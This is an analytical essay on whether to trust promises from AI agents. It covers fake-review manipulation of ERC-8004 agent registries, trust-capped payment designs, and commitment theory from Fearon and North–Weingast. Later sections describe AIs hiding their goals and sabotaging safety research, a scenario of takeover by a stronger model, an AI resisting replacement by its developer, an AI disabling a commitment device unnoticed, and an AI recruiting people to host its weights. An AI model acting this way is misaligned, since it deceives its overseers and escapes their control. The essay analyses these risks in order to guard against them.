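| Agents with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of leaving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
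| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing suspects | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents are little more than placeholders. More than half of those on Ethereum have never had a file attached. Registrations have kept growing, and Zhang and colleagues cite more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain-based markets by October, but these counts are a poor measure of how many agents are doing any work.

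### Ratings for a quarter of a cent

The registry prevents an agent's owner from rating the agent, but it only checks the owner's address. The owner can put a little money into a new wallet and submit ratings from there. On Base, one false rating costs about a quarter of a cent.

A single rating can move an agent's average score to any value, because a simple average does not limit the effect of extreme ratings. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average score of *m*, a new rating of (*n* + 1)τ − *nm* changes the average to τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. The registry accepts far larger numbers than that.

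Capping scores at 100 helps only a little. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90, which would cost about three cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each of the three blockchains needed only one perfect rating to reach 90.

The scores don't all measure the same thing either. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. On Ethereum, some people used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless even if every reviewer were honest.

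To find suspect reviewers, the researchers grouped those whose wallets had first received money from the same source. This is a reasonable clue but not proof. The method could wrongly flag genuine users who all got their starting money from one company, and it could miss a cheat who funded each wallet separately. So the true share of false reviewers could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

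Among agents that also had other ratings, the suspect ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and hardly changed it on Base. Xiong and colleagues think the patterns look more like automated activity than independent reviews.

They did not check whether anyone lost money as a result. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments they could trace. That is 259 times the cost of a false rating, but still too little to attract a serious thief. If manipulation is this common when there is almost nothing to steal, it will probably not become rarer when agents handle larger sums.

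### Repairing the ratings

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard:

1. Define a single test of whether an agent is active, and hide inactive ones from search results.
2. Give every label a fixed unit and range, with one standard label for an overall score.
3. Replace the simple average with a median or similar measure, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
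4. Require evidence of a real transaction, or at least show how many ratings have it.
5. Make influence expensive, for example with a stake that a false reviewer can lose, or by giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more.
6. Treat reviewers with a common source of money as one reviewer, and prevent an owner's whole group of wallets from rating its agent.

The researchers have reported their findings to the Ethereum team but have not built or tested these changes. The third change would do little alone. Rated agents on Base have about four ratings on average, so five false ones, costing less than two cents, would control the median. Evidence of payment is better, but an operator can pay its own second wallet and lose only the transaction fee. Taking a false reviewer's stake requires somebody to decide which reviews are false, which brings back the problem of the evaluator.

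The repairs probably work best together, because anyone faking reviews would then need separately funded wallets, real payments and money at risk, instead of just a few cents.

### Capping what false identities can take

Another approach is to accept that some identities are false and limit the total damage they can do. Zhang and colleagues' payment system, AgentValve, does this by treating trust as an amount of money that one party extends to another. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust connects the payer to the recipient, with enough unused capacity at every step. The system reserves that capacity until the payer reports whether the service was satisfactory.

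Suppose only two honest members have extended trust to a cheat's identities, $1,000 each. Together, those identities can put at most $2,000 of honest members' money at risk at any moment. The identities can't raise that limit by praising and trusting one another, because any money from an honest member has to pass through one of those two links.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve and two ordinary scoring rules with up to 10,000 false identities. The scoring rules let each well-rated identity receive a certain amount, so the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. Under AgentValve, it stayed at the original limit. AgentValve handles payments to service providers, but the same accounting could limit how much unpaid work a group of translators delivers to a client.

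A newcomer can buy its first trust by paying one of the system's trusted founding members a non-refundable fee of the same amount. Friedman and Resnick considered this kind of entry fee. Because of it, each extra false identity must pay to increase the limit.

The protection limits losses at any one moment, but not total losses over time. Each satisfactory payment adds to the trust between the two parties, so a patient impostor can raise its own limit by behaving well. If a victim doesn't notice the fraud before the deadline for feedback, the cheat can use the same capacity again.

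It can also block honest payments. In a network built from real Ethereum transactions, 44 of 100 sample payments were impossible because the chains of trust could not carry enough money, and even with the most generous limits tested, only 50 went through. In simulated networks with many more connections, nearly all payments went through. So the design may suit an established community of translators and clients better than a new market of strangers.

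### Whose record it is

Suppose the agent that offers promise A shows the translator a record of 200 jobs, all paid on time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* separates reputation, a party's public history, from trust, which depends on the particular job. That record could be more than enough to justify trust on one job and far too little on another.

She should first find out who earned the record. ERC-8004 identities can change owners, and a platform may register thousands of them for other people. One platform's account had received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. The registry keeps a public history of transfers, so she can ignore any rating from before the current owner acquired the identity. If Harbour Books is the owner, she should also check that the 200 jobs were Harbour's and not those of the firm that built its agent.

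She also needs to know that the people who left the ratings are real. A signed statement from a translator she can telephone, confirming that the client paid $3,000 within thirty days, is better evidence than a thousand anonymous scores. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends replacing a single score with signed statements about specific skills, such as translating legal documents. For a client, the equivalent would be a signed statement about paying on time.

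### Which version earned it

An ERC-8004 rating contains the agent's number, the reviewer's address, a score and two labels. None of these identifies the model that was running. An owner can therefore replace the model, the prompt and the tools without affecting the agent's average score. In Andon Labs' simulated shops, conduct changed a lot in a few months between models from the same company.

A change of model matters little if ordinary code or a standing order makes the payments, or if an operator with its own reputation backs them. But if the model decides whether to pay, the translator should count only the jobs since the last significant change. The registry shows when an owner changed the agent's file, but an operator can replace a model without touching the file, so she has to ask the operator for the date and may not be able to check the answer.

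### What was at stake

*Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. A client can do the same by making small payments. Suppose that 150 of the 200 jobs were worth less than $50, and another 38 were larger but came before the current model. That leaves 12 jobs of around $3,000 that she can use to judge this one.

With 200 payments and no defaults, she could be 95% confident that the default rate is below about 1.5%, but with 12 she can only be confident that it is below about 22%. Promise A is still worth accepting at a 22% default rate, because she would expect to receive about $2,340, compared with $1,800 from other work. But if this client is a patient impostor, the calculation doesn't apply, because its past payments are not a fair sample of what it will do next.

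So she should also ask how much the client owes other people now. If it owes $3,000 for each of forty translations, it could gain $120,000 by disappearing, more than twice the $49,500 that its good name was worth on the most generous assumptions. A platform that handles the client's payments could publish how much the client owes, which would be more useful to her than another hundred good ratings.

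The record is less useful for judging promise B. The ERC-8004 registries are less than a year old, so they contain no record of even one yearly payment made on time, let alone five. Paid invoices are irrelevant to promise C. The translator would need to hear from people who had received the kind of backing the client is offering her, after the client no longer needed their help.

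## Long-term promises from an AI whose power is growing

A client's payment record shows how it behaved while it still needed translators. In Promise C, the AI offers backing later, when it may no longer need anyone. Suppose an agent asks the translator to introduce it to the publishers she knows and to vouch for its work. In return, once it handles a large share of the country's translation business, it will send her well-paid commissions and support her bid to lead the national translators' association. The agent may intend to do this when it makes the offer, but she has to judge whether it will still have a reason to once it has that share of the business.

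### When the AI stops needing partners

Suppose that giving her this backing would cost the AI $50,000, and that its future dealings with her and with others who would hear of a breach are worth $60,000 to it. Suppose also that a breach would certainly come out and that the AI has posted no collateral. Then, in thousands of dollars, *g* = 50 and *V* = 60, so the AI does better to keep its word.

But when the backing is due, the AI may see some chance that it will soon manage without partners. If that chance is 10%, *V* falls to 0.9 × 60, or 54, and the AI still does better by keeping its promise. At 20%, *V* is 48 and the AI does better by breaking the promise. The switch happens when the chance passes one in six.

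Whether a promise holds therefore depends heavily on when it is due. If the chance starts at zero and grows by five percentage points a year, a promise due after three years holds, with *V* at 51, but the same promise due after four years fails. *g* also grows with what the AI must give up to keep the promise, so at a 10% chance it would keep a promise that required giving up 50 and break one that required giving up 55. If it has already stopped needing partners by the due date, *V* is zero and it has a reason to break any promise that requires giving something up.

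On the other hand, an AI that has become very rich might hardly notice the cost of a few commissions, so even a slight preference for keeping its word would be enough to make it pay the translator. But the translator can't verify that it has even that preference, and an AI that cares slightly more about some other use of the money would still break the promise.

### Why a rising power can't promise restraint

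The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why two governments that both know war is wasteful sometimes fight. Part of his answer is that a state gaining power can't commit itself to keeping its demands modest later.

In an example of his model with invented numbers, two states divide an income of 1 each year. Each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so a permanent income of 1 is worth 10 today. The winner of a war takes all the income from then on, and fighting costs each side 1. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning this year, but only 20% from next year on.

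If the declining state attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1, or 6, and the rising state expects 2. Both would prefer a permanent 70–30 split of the income, which is worth 7 to the declining state and 3 to the rising one. But next year, a war would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 1, to the declining state, so the rising state could then force it to accept 0.1 a year. Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's income, the declining state ends up with about 1 + 0.9, or 1.9. So it attacks now, although both know a better deal exists.

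In Fearon's account, the two states fully understand each other's aims, and neither is especially greedy. The distrust comes from their situation, which gives one side a reason to go back on the deal. The declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once the other state is stronger, rather than a later attack.

If the translator foresees a bad settlement later, she may refuse to help now, just as a declining state may attack now, and so turn down an offer that would have benefited both sides. Even an honest AI therefore has a reason to look for a way to bind itself. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by transferring away or limiting the sources of its new strength.

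The translator's help may itself be one source of the AI's growing power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for Leningrad's defence. According to Fearon, a main reason was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to press them for more. Similarly, each publisher the translator introduces to the AI makes it less dependent on her. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in concessions that affect later bargaining, wars against a rising rival, and wars that start because striking first is an advantage.

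### Payment in small steps, or payment now

The translator can split promise C into instalments, as she could with promise A. She introduces the AI to one publisher, it sends her a commission worth 5, and they repeat this for ten rounds. If its future dealings are still worth 60, the AI gains by stopping only if the chance that it can manage without partners is above about 92%.

This works only if no single step changes the AI's position much. Fearon makes the same point about territory, arguing that war over strategic land can happen only if even the smallest possible transfer would cause a sudden jump in one side's chances of winning. If nine of the publishers are small and the tenth controls most of the market, nearly all the risk is in the tenth introduction. She could leave that one until last and ask for full payment before making it.

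The AI's power can also grow in ways that have nothing to do with the translator. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers how great powers might share resources during very rapid AI progress. One option is for both sides to grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches. For this to work, each side must be able to see the other's strength, no single breach can be decisive, and both must be patient. Forethought worries that one side could secretly build up the decisive technology. Similarly, the translator sees the AI's emails and commissions, but she probably wouldn't know if its operator moved it to a much more capable model overnight.

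Renegotiating every few years is another way of dividing up a long promise. Forethought gives the example of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them. But whoever is stronger at each review gets better terms, and both sides may race to be stronger. An AI that expects to grow more powerful would probably favor this arrangement. The translator should fix all the terms at the start and use small steps only to carry them out.

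Immediate payment avoids the problem. If the backing would be worth $50,000 to her and she thinks there is a 40% chance of getting it, the promise is worth $20,000 on average, and she should prefer any payment today of more than $20,000. The payment has to be one the AI can't undo, such as money in her bank account rather than an endorsement the AI can withdraw. Shares in the AI's own business don't qualify, because their value would depend on how whoever controlled the business treated small shareholders. However, an AI offering promise C may have very little to pay with yet.

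### Giving the weaker side a veto

English kings were once in the AI's position. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for a year at 10%. When the year ended, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal, and the Crown didn't repay it until 1628.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain why concern for reputation wasn't enough to keep rulers honest. A king who might lose his throne in an expensive war cared little whether anyone would lend to him ten years later. Medieval rulers also turned on their lenders when a better source of money appeared. In the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews, who were, in the terms of promise C, partners he no longer needed.

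After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, which represented wealth holders. Only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it could check how the government had spent the money. The king could no longer dismiss judges as he pleased. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade. This suggests that lenders considered the Crown's promises safer.

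North and Weingast identify two reasons why the king kept to the arrangement. Parliament had already removed two kings, so its threat to do it again was believable. In return for its veto, Parliament also gave the Crown enough tax revenue to fight a war against France. Stasavage (2002) argues in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* that whether extra vetoes make a government's promises more credible depends on how a society's partisan interests line up. A veto doesn't protect lenders if the people who hold it would be happy to see them go unpaid.

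Under a similar arrangement, an AI might need the approval of a board on which its creditors had the deciding vote before it could rent more computing power or change its payment rules. This would work only if the board wanted the translator to be paid and the AI kept needing something the board controlled. Before the revolution, Charles I kept collecting customs revenue without Parliament's consent, and an AI that could find computers elsewhere could ignore its board in the same way. No single translator could obtain such a veto, although a developer or a government might.

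### Outside enforcers and obedience to law

A court can enforce a debt because the state is stronger than the debtor. This works for the translator as long as a company is responsible for the AI, but it can't work for every bargain. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that people and AIs couldn't credibly sign a contract not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue.

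Forethought suggests that rival powers could build an enforcer together, such as a military force controlled by AI systems that have to uphold a treaty between them. In the past, any enforcer strong enough to do this would have been worth capturing. Forethought hopes that the motives of a jointly designed AI could be tamper-proof and easy to check, but that assumes people will have learned how to verify an AI's goals.

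An enforcer matters most once one side becomes sure that it would win. In Forethought's example, two powers have equal chances of a decisive advantage that would give the winner 10,000 units of resources and leave the loser with 1. If each values resources by order of magnitude, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer 5,000 each. Each keeps preferring the even split until it puts its own chance of winning above about 92%. An AI could therefore want a deal in its first year and want to break it in its third, even if its goals haven't changed.

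Developers could instead try to build AIs that obey the law even when nobody could punish them. Such an AI would keep a contract because of its training, and this reason wouldn't weaken as *V* fell. Developers would find it hard to be sure in advance that they had succeeded, because an AI that obeyed only to avoid punishment would behave the same way as long as punishment was possible.

Obedience to the law also protects only promises that the law recognises, and promise C is probably too vague to qualify. Even with a proper contract, a law-abiding AI could wait until the translator had run out of time to sue, or campaign for a change in the law.

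Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that already expects people to switch it off has little more to fear from legal penalties. In their view, legal duties could deter AIs only once AIs had something to lose.

### AIs that help to bind themselves

Advanced AI might also provide better commitment devices. Forethought imagines a government handing certain decisions to an AI system that would punish a breach of a treaty even if punishment no longer served any purpose. It compares this to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for nuclear retaliation, though the AI could respond to a small breach with a small punishment. A government could also bind itself by building the treaty's terms into a system able to damage the government's own side if it broke the treaty.

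For promise C, the agent could set up a separate program that would cancel the agent's main computing contract unless an agreed judge confirmed by a certain date that the agent had supported the translator. The program would act as collateral that nobody had to hold. But Forethought notes that the other side may not be able to tell whether such a device works as described, and the translator has even fewer ways to check than a government.

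The device would also have to withstand an AI much more capable than the one that built it. Suppose the computing contract is worth 200 to the AI. If the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of disabling the program unnoticed, it expects to lose only 40 by breaking the promise, which is less than the 50 it saves. It would be better for a human security team to design the device, and the AI shouldn't be able to alter it afterwards.

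### Deals with an AI that may be hiding its goals

Developers face a version of the translator's problem if one of their own models might be working against them. Redwood Research imagines a company in March 2028 using a model that secretly wants power but is too weak to seize it, so the model quietly sabotages safety research. In December the company deploys a stronger model that also has hostile goals, and that model eventually takes over. Redwood thinks a deal with the weaker model could have prevented the takeover.

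In the proposed deal, the company donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI reveals its real goals, stops its sabotage, reports security flaws it knows about and doesn't try to take over the company. The foundation keeps most of the money invested until the world is more stable and researchers have better tools for examining what the AI did. If the AI kept its side of the deal, it can then spend the money on anything harmless.

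A weak model might accept an offer because it has poor alternatives. Redwood has in mind models with less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a model should also expect its developer to replace it with a more capable one, which may have different goals and no reason to reward its predecessor.

Suppose the weak model has a 1% chance of getting its way, a later hostile model has a 30% chance, and people stay in control the other 69% of the time. With the weak model's help, people could cut the later model's chance to 10% and raise their own to 90%. If they promise the weak model 5% of what they then control, its expected share is 4.5% and theirs is 85.5%. Both are much better off than without the deal.

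The weak model also has a reason to keep its side of the deal, because it receives its reward only if people stay in control. Redwood makes this point about promises that people can't check until later. But this reason lasts only while the model is weak. If its own chance of seizing control rose above 4.5%, it would gain more by breaking the deal, assuming it valued every share of the future in proportion to its size. An AI content with a small share might keep its word for much longer, and Redwood considers such AIs better partners.

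The calculation also depends on whether people keep their promises. If the model believes they will do so only half the time, its expected reward falls to 2.25%, and it has a reason to break the deal sooner. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* explains why a model might doubt people's promises. Researchers often put models in simulations without telling them, so a real offer may look like another test. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood and two collaborators have suggested that developers attach a credible "honest" tag to genuine offers and compensate AIs they have deceived for safety tests.

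Real evidence is scarce. In an experiment that Transformer describes, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, sometimes with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose, to see whether this would stop it from deceiving them. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money had no more effect than an offer to pass the model's objections on to Fish, who works on model welfare. So an offer can change a model's behaviour, but this result doesn't show that a model would keep a promise that went against its interests in return for a reward.

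### What people can check now and what they can check only later

What a developer buys makes more difference than how much it pays. After allowing for the risk that the AI cheats, a reasonable rating would be:

| What the AI provides | When people can check it | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of its own misconduct | Usually at once | Medium |
| Useful work, such as safety research | Partly at once, partly after months or years | Medium to high |
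| A promise not to seize power | Much later, if ever | Low to medium |

A developer can check a confession, such as the location of a planted software flaw, before paying for it. But the developer may not find out for years whether an AI gave its best effort on a difficult research problem, and could be relying on sabotaged work in the meantime.

The last promise is rated low, even though nothing would be worth more than a reliable guarantee that an AI won't seize power, because nearly every copy would have to keep it and nobody could tell an honest AI from one that was waiting for a better opportunity. Suppose the promise would be worth 100 if kept. If the developer had only a 20% chance of getting an honest promise, it should pay no more than 20, and an honest AI would then be underpaid for something it intended to do.

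A developer that buys research from an AI could reduce its risk by paying for one month of the AI's best work and using that work to train a replacement. The developer would then not need to trust the AI for long.

If an AI thinks future tools might expose its sabotage and lose it the reward, it has a reason to do the work properly even if those tools are never built. This works best on an AI that overestimates the tools, but an AI that does safety research is likely to know how weak they are.

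For the translator, a promise of lasting support belongs in the bottom row, and a commission with an advance in the top one.

### Letting AIs sign contracts and own property

Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them, as corporations can. They argue that this would make people safer, whether or not AIs are conscious. They start from the present arrangement, in which an AI is its developer's property. A developer whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gladly replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI with long-term plans would expect this and have a reason to resist, and the prospect of its resistance would give people a reason to act against it first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best move is to disable the other.

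A legal right not to be shut down wouldn't solve this, they argue, because people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AIs improved. Such a right also benefits one side only by making the other worse off, while trade benefits both. If AIs and people could make billions of small, enforceable bargains, each side would lose more from the end of that trade than it could gain by destroying the other.

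If an AI owned property and the law let people sue AIs, the translator could take it to court for what it owed her. The AI could sign promise C itself and lose money for breaking it. This would protect her better than a promise from an agent whose creators nobody can find.

The argument relies on AIs continuing to want something from people. Salib and Goldstein support this assumption with comparative advantage, the idea that you can profit by hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. Suppose an hour of computing lets an AI produce either 20 translations or one chip design worth $10,000. Each translation then costs the AI $500 in lost design work, so it gains by paying a person $200 to do it. Both sides benefit even though the AI translates far faster.

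But this holds only while computing time is scarce. If the AI could rent another hour for $1,000, each translation would cost it $50, and the translator would lose the job unless she accepted less than that. Salib and Goldstein expect mutually useful bargains to last longer than many people think, but not necessarily forever. They also accept that these rights would leave open many routes to catastrophic conflict. In the terms of promise C, contract rights would raise *V* for some years but help much less once the AI had no further use for human work.

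*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AIs should own their own weights and the computers they run on. It also discusses why a superintelligent AI would remain loyal after gaining these rights. One reason is that the legal order would protect it from other AIs as well as from people. This reason could still hold after the AI stopped needing translators, but probably not if one AI became far stronger than all the others. A drawback of the proposal is that it would make an AI's ownership of its weights and computers inalienable, like a person's right to their own body, so the AI presumably couldn't pledge them as collateral.

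### Objections to bargaining at all

Some people think nobody should make such deals. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggested a way for people to promise AIs a later reward for being safe and useful over a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. In the comments, Stephen Fowler objected that this would give AIs more ways to manipulate people and make blackmail more credible. He also thought it unwise for prominent researchers to believe they owed something to a non-human entity, and worried that researchers would begin negotiating on their own. Knight Lee replied that things had already gone seriously wrong if people needed such deals, but agreed that any promises should mainly affect the distant future, after the danger had passed.

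Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would always gain more by breaking a deal than by keeping it. Nardo answered that the proposal was meant for AIs without a decisive advantage, and that a credible reward makes keeping the deal more attractive. They could both be right, since they have different AIs in mind. The remaining disagreement is about how long AIs will lack a decisive advantage, and whether anyone will notice when that changes.

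Paying for confessions can also backfire. Transformer gives the example of offering $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model has schemed. A model could respond by scheming more and keeping the evidence to sell. Salib adds that confessing may be a bad bargain for a model, because its developer will probably alter it or hold it back from use. A model that foresees this may refuse or cheat, so the reward has to be worth more to it than what it gives up by confessing.

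### What to ask for before helping

The translator can ask for several things before she introduces the AI to anyone:

| Request | Could an AI with bad intentions agree? |
|---|---|
| A fixed sum now, in money it can't take back | Yes, if it has the money |
| A named act and date, with a judge she trusts | Yes, because agreeing costs it almost nothing |
| A company's signature and a guaranteed sum if the backing doesn't appear | Yes, if it can deceive the company or the company is dishonest too |
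| A reward after each introduction | Yes, until it has got what it needs |
| A lasting veto for people it can't replace or bypass | Only by giving up real power, unless it knows a way around the veto |
| Freedom to tell the AI's operator about the offer | Probably not, if its plan depends on secrecy |

She should still ask for the money, because the payment protects her whatever the AI intends, which no amount of reassurance can do. But it isn't evidence of good intentions, since a dishonest AI that was willing to wait would pay too.

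The veto and the freedom to tell the operator are better tests, because they would hinder a dishonest AI much more than an honest one. A refusal is therefore a bad sign. Acceptance is only mildly encouraging, since a patient AI might accept both and wait. If the operator is dishonest, telling it achieves nothing, and she would do better to ask someone independent, such as a lawyer or the translators' association.

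None of these requests protects anyone else. Introducing an agent to publishers is ordinary business, but an AI might instead ask her to rent servers in her name, open accounts for it or store a copy of its weights. Her help could make the AI much harder to stop, and the people who might suffer would have no say in the deal. She should refuse such a request however good the terms are, and tell the operator and the company that developed the model.
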